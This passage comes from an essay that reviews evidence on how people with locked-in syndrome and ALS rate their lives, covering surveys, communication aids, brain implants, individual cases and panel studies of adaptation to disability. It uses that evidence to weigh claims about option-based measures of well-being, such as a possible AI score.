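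The exception was communication. Patients who relied on a yes/no code in 2013 had a median rating of 2, against 3 for those who did not. The difference disappeared once Rousseau and colleagues adjusted for suicidal thoughts, but that adjustment may hide a real effect, since being unable to say more than yes or no could lead to suicidal thoughts. Patients with an electronic communication device also had lower ratings than those without one, with medians of 1.5 and 3, although this difference was not statistically significant. Patients who have recovered their speech have less need of a device and may be happier for other reasons, which could explain the difference. The comparison therefore cannot show how getting a device would affect a particular patient.

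### Patients with ALS

ALS patients should be considered separately because many of them stay alive only by accepting a ventilator. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, visited 19 Polish patients at home for interviews lasting three to four hours, with breaks. The interviewers read each question aloud and showed it on a tablet. Nine patients answered with an eye tracker, six by blinking and three with both, and one could still speak a little. In everyday life only one of the 19 used an eye tracker. The others had no access to one and communicated by blinking.

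The 19 patients' median ACSA rating was 1, close to the French median of 1.5 in 2007. Eleven patients gave positive ratings and eight gave negative ones. Five had clinically relevant depression, and about half had milder low mood.

The same patients looked better off on a second measure, in which each person names the five areas of life that matter most to them, weights them and says how satisfied they are with each. Seventeen of the 19 scored above the midpoint, so at least six of the eight people with negative ACSA ratings did too. This shows how much the result depends on the question. A patient who no longer lists sport among the five areas does not score lower for being unable to play it, but the ACSA reminds the same patient of their best years.

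Five patients scored zero on the standard scale of physical function in ALS, so they could neither move their limbs nor speak. All five reported a positive quality of life, and none had clinically significant depression. If these were ACSA ratings, as the accompanying analysis indicates, all eight negative ratings came from patients with more function. The level claim predicts the opposite pattern, although five people are far too few to show that losing one's remaining movement makes life better, and Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues warn that their numbers do not support reliable statistics.

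In *Eye‐tracking–based assessment suggests preserved well‐being in locked‐in patients*, Linse, Rüger and colleagues (2017) studied ALS patients in Germany who answered through eye-tracking computers. They screened 30 patients, and the 11 who completed the study reported good quality of life. Yoshiki and colleagues give the patients' mean score on the World Health Organization's five-question well-being index as 63.6, slightly above the reference value of 60. Ten of the 11 lived at home with round-the-clock nursing, which many patients elsewhere do not have. Linse and colleagues add that the patients' good quality of life seemed to come at the expense of their relatives' quality of life.

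### The people who did not answer

Of the 168 people invited, 103 are missing from the 2008 analysis. From the survey data alone, the share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all the missing people were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy.

Neither extreme is likely. Half of the 168 would be happy if 37 of the missing 103 (36 per cent) were, which is half the rate among the people whose answers Bruno and colleagues analysed. So most of the 168 would still be happy if unhappy people were somewhat less likely to take part, but not if they were much less likely to. The range for the Polish survey, calculated the same way, is 11 to 92 per cent, because the patient organisation emailed 103 families and only 19 interviews resulted.

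The missing people may well have been worse off. In Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* (2022), Fernando Vidal, a historian and medical anthropologist, points out that so much non-response may have left Bruno and colleagues with an unusually happy group. Bruno and colleagues raise the same possibility. The 26 people who replied but skipped questions had less education and more physical pain than the 65 in the analysis, and earlier research links both to lower satisfaction with life. Rousseau and colleagues, by contrast, found no differences in background or health between those who gave a rating in 2007 and those who didn't.

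Pain may be a larger problem than the ratings show. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain and said it affected their sleep, thinking and quality of life. Most of them had not told clinical staff. Patients who cannot easily report pain to a nurse may also be unable to complete a questionnaire, so surveys may miss them.

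Recruiting through an association also affects who is surveyed. Members have someone who signed them up and helps with their mail, and Undark reports that researchers are concerned they also get better care than most patients. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* avoided this by starting from a national rehabilitation register. The register included ten people over eight years, four of whom took part in the questionnaires and interviews.

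Three of those four scored below zero on the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire on which zero represents a state as bad as death. Three of the five EQ-5D questions concern mobility, self-care and usual activities, so a paralysed person scores badly almost regardless of mood. The EQ-5D is therefore much closer to a capacity-based measure than to a self-assessment, and these scores conflict less with the French ratings than they appear to.

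The surveys also miss patients who died before anyone could question them. Steven Laureys, a neurologist and one of Bruno's co-authors, told Undark that many of the deaths he sees in intensive care follow a decision by doctors not to intervene. The selection is stronger in ALS. According to *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, more than 90 per cent of patients die rather than accept a tracheostomy, the opening in the windpipe that long-term ventilation usually requires. Those who accept it may be people who already expected to cope.

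The Polish survey offers a partial check, because 12 of its patients started invasive ventilation in an emergency, without planning to. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of patients who had planned it. Seventeen of the 19 patients were using invasive ventilation, and 17 said they would choose it again. So even some people who never chose ventilation seem to do reasonably well, though they too could take part in the survey only if their families answered emails for them.

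Some patients also leave the population that surveys can reach later on, because their ventilation is withdrawn. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* cites a German group of ALS patients whose doctors had withdrawn long-term ventilation. Forty-one per cent of these patients had partly or completely lost their eye movements. Complete loss of communication is a recognised reason for withdrawal, so in countries that allow it, the patients with the least capacity tend to drop out. Polish law gave patients no way to discontinue ventilation, so this problem is smaller there.

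These deaths make the surveys a poor guide to what a newly paralysed patient should expect. They do less to weaken the case against the level claim, because that claim is about how people with few options are doing while they are alive. Even so, surveys that are missing the unhappiest patients will overstate how well the group is doing.

### Answering through a carer

Locked-in patients nearly always need help to fill in a paper questionnaire. Bruno and colleagues told helpers in writing not to influence the answers. Rousseau and colleagues did not record whether a patient or a carer had completed each form. Carers gave nearly all the answers in *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome*, and reported that seven patients had expressed satisfaction with life and that five were occasionally depressed. These are the carers' impressions,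 so they are rather weak evidence of how the patients would have rated themselves.

The resulting error could go in either direction. A patient who depends on a spouse for every meal may not want to tell that spouse that life is miserable, and would then answer too positively. But a carer who fills in the form from their own opinion would probably make the answers too negative. In Poland, carers judged the patients to be significantly more depressed than the patients said they were.

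Interviews by eye tracker reduce the carer's role, yet they still produced many positive answers. This suggests that carers did not invent the good ratings in France, although patients may also present themselves as happier than they are to a visiting researcher. In *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?*, van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people in writing over 23 to 79 days each, using encrypted documents that only the participant could open. Participants could take their time and answer without a relative reading along.

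That method would suit a survey of well-being, but van Balen and colleagues studied what communication is like and did not collect ratings. They argue that general quality-of-life questionnaires miss much of what matters to these patients, such as whether other people still treat them as full persons. Other recent work is also qualitative. In *Locked‐in syndrome*, Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues (2024) built a life story from interviews and autobiographical documents by one 54-year-old man and his wife. Such studies help explain how a person lives with the syndrome, but they cannot be used to estimate how many people live well with it.

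### Resuscitation and euthanasia

In the 2008 survey, 58 per cent of patients did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with an optimistic reading. Only half of the happy patients wanted resuscitation, compared with 14 per cent of the unhappy ones. Bruno and colleagues concede that this makes it harder to tell what the happy patients meant by their ratings.

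The ratings may have been too high, or patients may be content with life and still not want to be resuscitated. Someone who has spent months recovering from a brainstem stroke may fear further brain damage, or a second stay in intensive care, more than death. A yes/no question cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The answers also vary a great deal between surveys and over time. In 2007, 67 per cent of Rousseau and colleagues' respondents, from the same association, were in favour of resuscitation. Bruno and colleagues had asked specifically about cardiac arrest, which may explain part of the gap. Only 15 of the 23 patients who wanted resuscitation in 2007 still wanted it in 2013. Because the answers are so unstable, it would be a mistake to treat the 58 per cent as a more honest measure of how patients judge their lives than the ACSA ratings.

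Far fewer patients wanted to die. In the 2008 survey, four of the 59 people who answered the question (7 per cent) expressed a wish for euthanasia, and two did in Rousseau and colleagues' 2007 round. Euthanasia was illegal in France, so the question was hypothetical for these respondents. In a Belgian survey included in Yoshiki and colleagues' review, two of eight patients were considering euthanasia at the time. Belgian law allows it, but eight patients are too few to tell whether that explains the higher proportion.

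Many more patients have considered euthanasia than want it. Yoshiki and colleagues report that 53 per cent of the patients in the 2008 survey had considered it at some point, and that 32 per cent had suicidal thoughts occasionally or often. In the review's summary, they write that between 27 and 68 per cent of patients across the studies had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia. The upper figure appears to be a mistake, since 68 per cent is the share of patients in the 2008 survey who never had suicidal thoughts.

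Thurn, Chiò and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the surface*, distinguish in ALS patients between a general wish for death to come sooner and thoughts of ending one's own life. A patient can refuse resuscitation without having either. In the Polish survey, eight of the 19 patients had rated their lives below zero, but only two of the 19 had a clinically significant wish for an earlier death. So most of the patients who thought their lives were going badly had no such wish.

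### What is left of the case against the level claim

The surveys show that a substantial number of people with locked-in syndrome are happy by their own account, though they do not establish that most are. More than a quarter of the people invited in 2008 rated their lives at or above the midpoint of a scale whose top was their best time before the paralysis, even when every missing answer is counted as below the midpoint. If losing nearly all of one's options made life far worse in every case, almost no one should have given such a rating.

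A defender of the level claim can reply that people with far fewer options may usually be much worse off, with a resilient minority. The surveys cannot rule this out, partly because nobody knows how the same patients would have rated an ordinary year before their stroke. Comparisons with other patients are mixed. Rousseau and colleagues found that their respondents' ratings were lower than those of people with whiplash injuries, but higher than those of people with facial prostheses or a new diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Yoshiki and colleagues cite a study in which Bernheim used the ACSA with some 2,500 people with various conditions, and locked-in patients stood out as one of the groups with poor ratings.

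Many of these patients could speak or move to some extent. Of the 65 people in the 2008 analysis, 55 per cent had regained some speech, more than a third could speak in sentences, and 70 per cent had regained some movement in their limbs. In Rousseau and colleagues' survey, 71 per cent had the classic form of the syndrome, yet 61 per cent of all respondents got about independently in an electric wheelchair. All seven of the people still locked in when van Balen and colleagues interviewed them had the incomplete form.

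So the happy patients in 2008 might have been mostly the ones who had recovered the most, but the totals limit how far this can be true. About 36 of the 65 patients had some speech. Even if all of them were happy, at least 11 of the 29 without speech must also have been happy to reach the total of 47. By the same reasoning, at least one or two of the roughly 20 patients who had regained no limb movement must have been happy. The totals are consistent with there being no happy patients among those with neither speech nor limb movement.

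The Polish study provides better evidence about patients with so little function. Nearly all of its 19 patients communicated day to day by blinking, and 11 rated their lives positively, apparently including all five with no measurable function left. The level claim should describe this group best, but it describes many of them badly. However, the sample was small, the patients had devoted families, and the researchers reached them through a single organisation.

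Whether the French ratings count against an AI score depends on how the designer sets it up. If the score ignores help from carers, nearly everyone in these surveys comes out very low, and the ratings are good evidence that the score does not track how well people are doing. If it includes carers and a long time horizon, a patient who can speak in sentences to a willing helper may score quite well, and their happiness then does not count against the score. The two French surveys fit such a score in one respect. Better ratings were associated with speech and with not relying on a yes/no code, both of which greatly increase what a patient can get others to do, while most other physical differences showed no clear link.

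No survey reaches people in the complete locked-in state who have no brain interface, the group that scores zero on empowerment. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, considers a similar group, patients who seem unconscious at the bedside but whose brain activity shows that they are aware. He accepts that good ratings from other disabled people do not mean that these patients would give good ratings too. But he argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who says these patients' lives are not worth living, because outsiders have so often been wrong about severe disability. This is a reason not to act on a score of zero as if it showed how such a person feels.

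## Communication aids, brain implants and individual cases

Testing the gain claim, that adding options makes a person better off, requires evidence about the same people before and after a change, which the surveys do not provide. For locked-in patients, the usual gain is a better way to communicate, and there is some reason to expect this to matter more than other gains. According to *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, quality of life in ALS does not depend on physical function in general, but patients whose speech is impaired rate their quality of life lower than patients who speak normally.

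### Before and after a communication aid

Corallo and colleagues (2017) came closest to testing the gain claim. They followed 15 Italian patients who had become locked in after a brain haemorrhage, and assessed their mood and quality of life about a month after onset and again three months later, when the patients were using a communication aid. Quality of life, anxiety and depression had all improved. Yoshiki and colleagues report that the average anxiety score fell from 21 to 16. They describe 16 as normal, although scores from 14 to 17 count as mild anxiety in their own table of cut-offs. Linse, Aust and colleagues (2018) point out in *Communication Matters* that the patients' carers were also less anxious, had more energy and were more active socially.

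The timing makes it hard to isolate the aid's effect. One month after a brainstem haemorrhage is close to the worst point of most of these patients' lives, and many things other than the aid could have made the next three months better. All 15 were in hospital at the first assessment, and seven had gone home by the second. Some had probably recovered a little movement, and all had had time to take in what had happened. Mood also tends to improve over longer periods. Among the patients whom Rousseau and colleagues followed in France, the share with anxiety or a mood disorder fell from 55 to 31 per cent in six years, though fewer people answered the second time. Physical disability can also raise scores on the depression questionnaire, so a patient who is recovering physically may score as less depressed without feeling any happier.

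Corallo and colleagues had no control group, so their results are consistent with either a large benefit from the aid or none. A better study would give the aid to half the patients immediately and to the other half three months later, and compare the two groups just before the second group received it. Few doctors would deliberately keep a newly paralysed patient from communicating for three months, so the study would best suit a hospital with fewer devices than patients. Some patients there have to wait anyway, and the hospital could draw lots for who goes first.

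### Eye trackers

Eye trackers have been studied more, mostly by comparing people at a single point in time. Linse and colleagues' 2018 review found several such studies, and two that followed patients over time, in which eye-tracker users reported better well-being or quality of life. One of these studies compared ten ALS patients who used an eye tracker with ten who did not use one, and the users were clearly better off.

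However, people who get an eye tracker differ from people who don't. The same review describes a study of 50 ALS patients in which 96 per cent of those advised to get a communication device accepted one. Those who refused often had frontotemporal dementia, which could itself lower their quality of life. This difference makes the devices look better than they are, whereas the bias in the French survey probably made them look worse.

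One way to address this is to ask each user to make the comparison. *Eye tracking communication devices in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2013) reports on 35 regular users in late-stage ALS, who rated their communication problems with no aid, with an eye tracker and, in some cases, with a letter board. The board helped, and the eye tracker helped considerably more. Users also reported a large improvement in quality of life on a scale that measures the effects of assistive devices. These results are good evidence that eye trackers help people who keep using them. But the study excluded people who had tried one and given up, and users asked what a device has done for them may be rating the device more than their life.

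People who have a good communication device may still rate their quality of life as low. Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*, studied 15 German ALS patients who all had their own eye trackers and typically used them for about 11 hours a day. Their median rating of their quality of life was 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so at least eight of the 15 put themselves below the midpoint, though a quarter gave ratings of 8 or above. Three had clinically relevant depression. When the patients rated the five areas of life that mattered most to them, the results were better, with a median of 66 out of 100. These findings do not show that the eye trackers failed to help, because nobody knows how the patients would have rated their lives without them.

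People's choices when they get or are offered a device are also evidence. Linse and colleagues cite the case of a locked-in man who had asked doctors not to resuscitate him. He then received a computer that he could control with tiny head movements, and when he later went into hospital with pneumonia, he asked for full treatment instead. His clinicians attributed the change to his being able to communicate again. A decision with such serious consequences is harder to dismiss than a small difference in a questionnaire score, although this is one case and the explanation comes from the people who treated him.

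Other patients decline communication devices. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* describes a locked-in man who tried three systems and found the eye tracker the least tiring. He did not want it, though it would have let him communicate without his carers and perhaps operate a television or radio. He had full-time care, and his regular carers knew him well enough to guess letters and whole words from context, so conversation was already fast. Hordila and colleagues cite a survey in which most locked-in patients preferred letter codes or body movements even when more advanced electronic aids were available.

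The eye tracker would have raised this man's option score but added nothing he wanted as long as his circumstances stayed the same. Kreps's account of menus predicts this result for an item that a person is sure never to choose. If the man's regular carers left, the device might suddenly become valuable, because new carers could not finish his words for him. An assistant that asked him would learn that he didn't want the device now, but could still keep one ready.

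Learning to use a device also takes work. The patient whom Zhang and colleagues treated began with one ten-minute session a day, in which he practised holding his gaze and selecting his own name. By the third month he was doing more than five sessions a day of 30 to 60 minutes each. A formula based only on what a person can do at the end of training omits this effort, which a tired patient may reasonably refuse to make.

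### Brain implants

An implanted brain-computer interface records signals from electrodes in or on the brain while the patient tries to move or speak, and a computer converts the signals into clicks, letters or words. These devices have become much faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reports a record of 78 words per minute, about twice the speed of typing on a smartphone and half that of ordinary conversation.

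Far fewer researchers have examined how this affects users' lives. Dohle and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of people with paralysis or speech loss, published up to the end of 2024. Most reported how accurately the computer decoded the signals or how well the person did at a task. Only 20 reported any clinical outcome, such as the person's health or everyday functioning. Fewer than 20 are relevant here, because many of those studies tested hand and arm function in people with spinal injuries, and the rest may have measured outcomes other than well-being.

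Recent implant trials mostly report safety and performance. The main outcome in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling* was safety. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than eight months and could hold conversations at their own pace. The results it summarises are accuracy and length of use. In *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues (2026) found 21 existing measures possibly relevant to communication implants and concluded that none fully captures the benefit. Some of the team work for the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, so they have an interest in finding measures that show a benefit.

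van Balen, Ramsey and Vansteensel (2026), in *Relational personhood*, warn that ordinary quality-of-life scales may show no improvement even when an implant matters a great deal to its user. Many severely paralysed people already rate their lives highly, which leaves little room for the rating to rise. Yet participants in trials describe large effects, such as a father and daughter who could get to know each other again. The researchers propose a questionnaire about whether users can express who they are, and whether they and the people close to them treat each other as full persons.

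This is partly right, but lack of room on the scale cannot be the whole explanation. The median patient in Aust and colleagues' study rated life at 4 out of 10, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If implants greatly improve such patients' lives, an ordinary rating should be able to show it. The proposed questions, such as how far the implant helps a person to be seen for who they are, would also measure something narrower than well-being. The answers could show that the implant helps with relationships, but not how much better the person's life is overall.

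The longest detailed record of home use concerns a Dutch woman with ALS who received a brain implant in 2015, at 58. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) follows her for more than seven years. She could produce a click by trying to move her right hand, and she used the clicks to select letters or call a carer. At first she used the implant only outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. She relied on the implant more as she lost control of her eyes, and by late 2019 she had stopped using the eye tracker. After the researchers added a night mode in 2020, she kept the system on for 20 to 24 hours a day.

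She used the implant mainly to call a carer, who would then ask yes/no questions. She answered by moving the corner of her mouth, the only voluntary movement she had left. She could have spelled out her request with the implant, and each letter would have carried more information than a "yes", but she preferred the questions. Vansteensel and colleagues suggest that she had trouble seeing the screen or that questions were faster. For more than three years, the implant's click was her only way of getting a carer's attention, including at night when she needed medication or suction to clear her airway. She evidently valued being able to call someone reliably at any time more than being able to spell.

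Vansteensel and colleagues' main article reports accuracy and hours of use but no rating of how her life was going. Her years of use and regular requests for changes to the software leave little doubt that she wanted the implant. Almost six years after the operation it began to fail, most likely because the disease was damaging her brain. Her carers could no longer tell whether she had called them on purpose. She stopped using it in March 2023, and in the following months she lost the movement of her mouth and entered the complete locked-in state.

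### The complete locked-in state

In 2017 a team that included the neuroscientists Niels Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary appeared to have found a way to question people in the complete locked-in state without surgery. The researchers put sensors on the heads of patients with ALS, asked them yes/no questions and worked out the answers from changes in blood oxygen in the brain (Aleteia, *New technology gives complete locked-in syndrome sufferers hope*, 2017). The study attracted wide attention, partly because the patients seemed to answer "yes" when asked whether they were happy.

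In 2019 the German Research Foundation found mishandled data and flawed analysis in two of Birbaumer and Chaudhary's papers on brain-computer interfaces, including the 2017 study. According to Undark, both papers were then retracted, and the foundation asked for its grant money back. Birbaumer and Chaudhary still defend the work, and more than 70 scientists have publicly supported them.

Flawed analysis is especially damaging here because a device that gives random answers will get about half of all yes/no questions right. Answers about happiness are informative only if the device has already done clearly better than chance on questions whose answers the researchers know. The retraction means that the study provides no evidence that the patients were happy or that they were unhappy.

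Graham discusses a patient whose case illustrates a sounder test. Doctors had believed for 12 years that this man was in a vegetative state. In a brain scanner, he answered questions by imagining one activity for "yes" and another for "no". He correctly gave his own name, where he was and the name of a support worker he had met only after his injury. He also answered that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television. His correct answers to the factual questions give us good reason to believe these other answers, which are encouraging, though he could still have been deeply unhappy.

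In March 2022 Birbaumer's team published a new study in *Nature Communications*, in which a completely locked-in man with a brain implant spelled out sentences. Undark reports that he asked to listen to his favourite music, eat curry and watch films with his child. Sentences are much better evidence of communication than yes/no answers, because random letters would almost never form a coherent request. The journal said it was confident in its checks on the paper.

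Birbaumer took the requests as clear signs that the man could still enjoy life. He also showed Undark an unpublished video in which the man answered yes/no questions about his well-being, indicating that he appreciated his life, was rarely sad and found his life meaningful. Birbaumer wrote that the man's quality of life was "excellent". The requests show that the man wanted things and had a relationship he cared about. The stronger conclusion about his quality of life rests on yes/no answers that other researchers cannot examine, and on the judgement of a scientist with a large stake in the result. Birbaumer accepted that too few completely locked-in patients have had implants for anyone to draw conclusions about such patients as a group. In the three years after the operation, the man's communication became slower and less clear, and his doctor suspected a technical problem.

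People who lost all means of responding and later recovered could provide another kind of evidence. A commenter on Undark's article described this happening after a drug reaction. A nurse assumed that the commenter was no longer aware and walked away. The commenter spent the next few hours trying to scream, reports 33 years of post-traumatic stress, and would rather die than go through it again. Nobody has verified this account, and a few hours of terror among strangers may be very different from years at home with a family who know that the person is conscious. Still, people who can describe this state through an implant are no longer isolated in the way the commenter was.

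The level claim is hard to test at the bottom of the scale. A device that lets a completely locked-in person rate their life also raises their score above zero, so no one can report on life at zero while living it.

### Contented and unhappy lives

One contented person with locked-in syndrome is enough to refute the view that nobody can live well with it, and one who finds it unbearable for years refutes the view that everybody adapts. Individual cases cannot show how common either outcome is, especially since the people whose stories reach the public have usually written a book, gone to court or met a journalist, which takes determination and a lot of help.

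Julio Lopes had a stroke in 1993. Almost thirty years later he was living in a small flat in Paris and going to the theatre, the cinema and the local park with a carer. He told Undark that he was happier than he had ever thought possible in his situation, though daily life was not always easy. His first communication aid was a stick attached to a helmet, and two phrases took him an hour. He now uses small head movements to select letters through a camera, answers emails and has written a book. He also has round-the-clock care and financial support from the government, so we cannot tell how much of his contentment comes from the better device.

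The Spanish man in Hordila and colleagues' study had his stroke in 1999, three months after his wedding. For months his family did not tell him how serious his condition was, and when he worked it out, he became depressed. At first he could only blink yes or no. Then he and his wife devised a system that needs only a sheet of paper. He blinks to choose a row of letters, and the other person reads out the row until he blinks again. He calls the day they succeeded the best day of his life, which is striking support for the gain claim. He later learned to use a computer with a joystick, wrote two books and describes himself as generally happy. He still prefers the sheet with his wife and uses the computer with people who don't know the system.

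His account also describes hardship. A badly chosen wheelchair restricted his life for four years. He cries uncontrollably at emotional events, which makes it practically impossible for him to attend funerals. His wife worked all day and cared for him at night until she felt like "a zombie". He eventually chose to move into a residential home because he felt he was a burden to her and his parents. They remain married and describe their relationship as normal, although they think other people do not see them as a couple.

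Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke in December 1995. He dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking his left eyelid as an assistant read out the alphabet, and died in March 1997, days after its publication. The book is funny and full of pleasure in memory and imagination, but it also describes his grief at being unable to touch his son, so it would be a mistake to count him as either contented or miserable. Psychiatric Times credits Bauby and other patients with teaching doctors that being unable to communicate is much more frightening than being unable to move. It adds that some patients have used their regained communication to report depression and suicidal feelings. An aid can therefore make patients look worse off to the people around them when the only change is that they can now report their distress.

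Tony Nicklinson, a British man, had a stroke in 2005 that left him paralysed below the neck and unable to speak. He had a devoted family and careful nursing, and he could spell out words with a letter board and later with a computer that responded to his blinks. He found his life intolerable and for years consistently wanted to end it. Since he could not do so without help, he asked the High Court in London to rule that a doctor could lawfully end his life. The judges refused in August 2012. He stopped eating and died of pneumonia less than a week after the ruling.

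Nicklinson had time to adapt, people who loved him and a working communication device, the things researchers most often recommend. His computer gave him many more options than a yes/no code would have, and he used it to argue that he should be allowed to die. He could explain this wish at length and it was settled, so it would be hard to attribute it to early shock or a failure to understand his situation.

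## Studies that follow people into disability

Julio Lopes found contentment after his stroke, but Tony Nicklinson never did. To learn which outcome is more typical, researchers need ratings from many people both before and after they became disabled, but the most famous study of the subject has none from before.

### Accident victims and lottery winners

In 1978 the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 lottery winners and 22 people who had experienced neither event. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average and the comparison group at 3.82, a statistically significant difference. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the study did not find that paralysed people end up as happy as anyone else, though writers often cite it as proof of this. The lottery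 winners averaged 4.00, but with so few people their small lead over the comparison group could easily be due to chance.

Brickman's team could only ask the accident victims to remember how happy they had been. Their answers averaged 4.41, far above the 3.32 that the comparison group gave for their own past. If the victims remembered correctly, their happiness fell by about 1.5 points after their accidents. If they had been about as happy before their accidents as the comparison group was when interviewed, the drop was about 0.9.

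Brickman was a leading advocate of adaptation theory, which holds that people get used to almost anything and return to their usual level of happiness. Replication Index (2026) objects that the theory cannot explain why some people find lasting happiness, such as couples who are happy together for fifty years.

### Why one survey is not enough

The economists Oswald and Powdthavee used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people every year and asks them to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. They looked at people who reported being unable to work because of long-term sickness or disability. For 61 of them, the survey had at least five consecutive years of ratings around the time the disability began. These people averaged about 4.8 in each of the two years before onset, 3.7 in the year of onset and 4.1 two years later.

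People without a disability averaged 5.28. A single survey two years after onset would have found a gap of about 1.2 points, without showing that nearly half a point of it was there before onset. The illness that led to the disability may still explain some of that earlier gap, because disability often follows years of declining health.

Asking people how their lives have changed is a poor substitute for comparing their ratings from before and after. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) followed patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation that diverts waste from the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Over the first month, their well-being rose by about four points on a 100-point scale. They had expected a rise of about ten, and afterwards they remembered one of about nine. In the same article, new amputees expected to gain seven points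 in three months and gained none. The eye-tracker users who reported that their devices had greatly improved their lives may also have remembered more improvement than there was.

### How much satisfaction returns

The psychologist Richard Lucas published the most pessimistic of the large studies in 2007. He followed 679 people in a German household panel for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in the British panel for shorter periods. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. If ratings follow a bell curve, the smaller drop would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 34th percentile, and the larger one to about the 10th. According to The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*, the results held when Lucas controlled for changes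 in employment and income.

Oswald and Powdthavee used the same British panel and found considerable recovery. Among people who could not work, they counted as severely disabled those who were also unable to do at least one of the following: do housework, climb stairs, dress or walk for ten minutes. They counted the rest as moderately disabled. They then estimated how much disability lowered a person's rating at first, and how much it lowered the rating of someone who had also been disabled for the previous three years.

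| Group and method | Effect at first (points) | Effect after three earlier years (points) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | 52% |
| Severe, fixed effects | −0.60 | −0.41 | 32% |
| Moderate, random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | None |
| Severe, random effects | −0.96 | −1.06 | None |

How much adaptation a study finds can depend on its statistical method. A fixed-effects analysis compares each person only with the same person in other years. A random-effects analysis also compares people with one another, so if people with long-lasting disabilities were less happy before they became disabled, it attributes some of that difference to the disability. Oswald and Powdthavee think Lucas found so little adaptation because his method resembled random effects, though they say they cannot be certain.

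Fixed effects suit this question better because adaptation is a change within one person. But the size of the recovery is still uncertain. When Oswald and Powdthavee included only people who stayed in the panel throughout, the severely disabled recovered 64 per cent of their loss instead of 32 per cent.

Severely disabled people recovered about 30 per cent of the happiness they had lost. It fell by 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale and then rose by about 0.2. The Incidental Economist mistakenly describes them as returning to about 30 per cent of their previous level of happiness, which would be a far larger loss.

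Later studies mostly find some recovery. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, analysed German men of working age with a fixed-effects model and concluded that their satisfaction eventually returned to the level of men without disabilities. Lucas had found almost no adaptation using the same German panel. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, studied a much larger British group of 9,543 people who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their ratings dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

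In Stockel's study, life satisfaction recovered more than people's ratings of their own health. This suggests that physical healing doesn't fully explain the recovery in life satisfaction. Some of it could still be response shift, in which people change what they mean by a given rating. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine someone thinking, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". They reply that long-term disability continues to lower ratings, which is hard to explain if disabled people reset the scale completely, though they could still have reset it partly.

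The British figures also provide some evidence for the gain claim. In the fixed-effects analysis, people who had recovered after being disabled for the previous three years rated their lives 0.06 of a point below what would otherwise be expected, compared with 0.41 below for those who were still severely disabled. Regaining abilities therefore seems to raise people's ratings by about a third of a point, even after they have had three years to adapt. This estimate is rough, since people who recover may have had milder conditions, and recovery can also bring relief from pain or a return to work.

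### Who recovers least

An average recovery of one-third could mean that everyone regained a third of what they had lost, or that a third of people recovered completely and the rest not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that averages can hide this kind of difference. The difference matters for locked-in syndrome because patients' ratings in the 2008 French survey were sharply divided.

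Severity is the clearest predictor of a poor outcome. For his doctoral thesis, Poole (2022) analysed nine rounds of a British household survey, measuring severity by the number of areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulty. Severity influenced the change in well-being more than any other factor he examined. Even when they did not last, severe disabilities lowered satisfaction by about half a point out of seven in the year they began.

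Recovery also depends on how long a disability lasts. *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* examined Australians before and after they became disabled. People whose disability lasted for only one survey period recovered fully, but those with chronic and severe disabilities had recovered little even ten years later. Similarly, a German analysis by Weick (2012) found that satisfaction fell substantially and did not steadily recover among people who came to need personal assistance and care. These people resemble locked-in patients more closely than most people in household panels do, because they too depend on someone else's help.

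People who need the most care may fare even worse than these studies suggest. In the German panel, people who needed more help were more likely to miss later interviews. In the British panel, Oswald and Powdthavee found no significant increase in dropout after people became disabled, but many people in their sample had much milder conditions.

Personality seems to explain some of the variation. In *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, Boyce and Wood found that people rated as agreeable before their disability began regained more of their lost satisfaction, and faster. The same may be true of locked-in patients, as Bruno and colleagues suspected. Gender appears to matter less. In *Adaptation To Disability*, Ta (2019) found no difference between men and women in how far they adapted to physical or mental disability.

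### An Australian study that found no paradox

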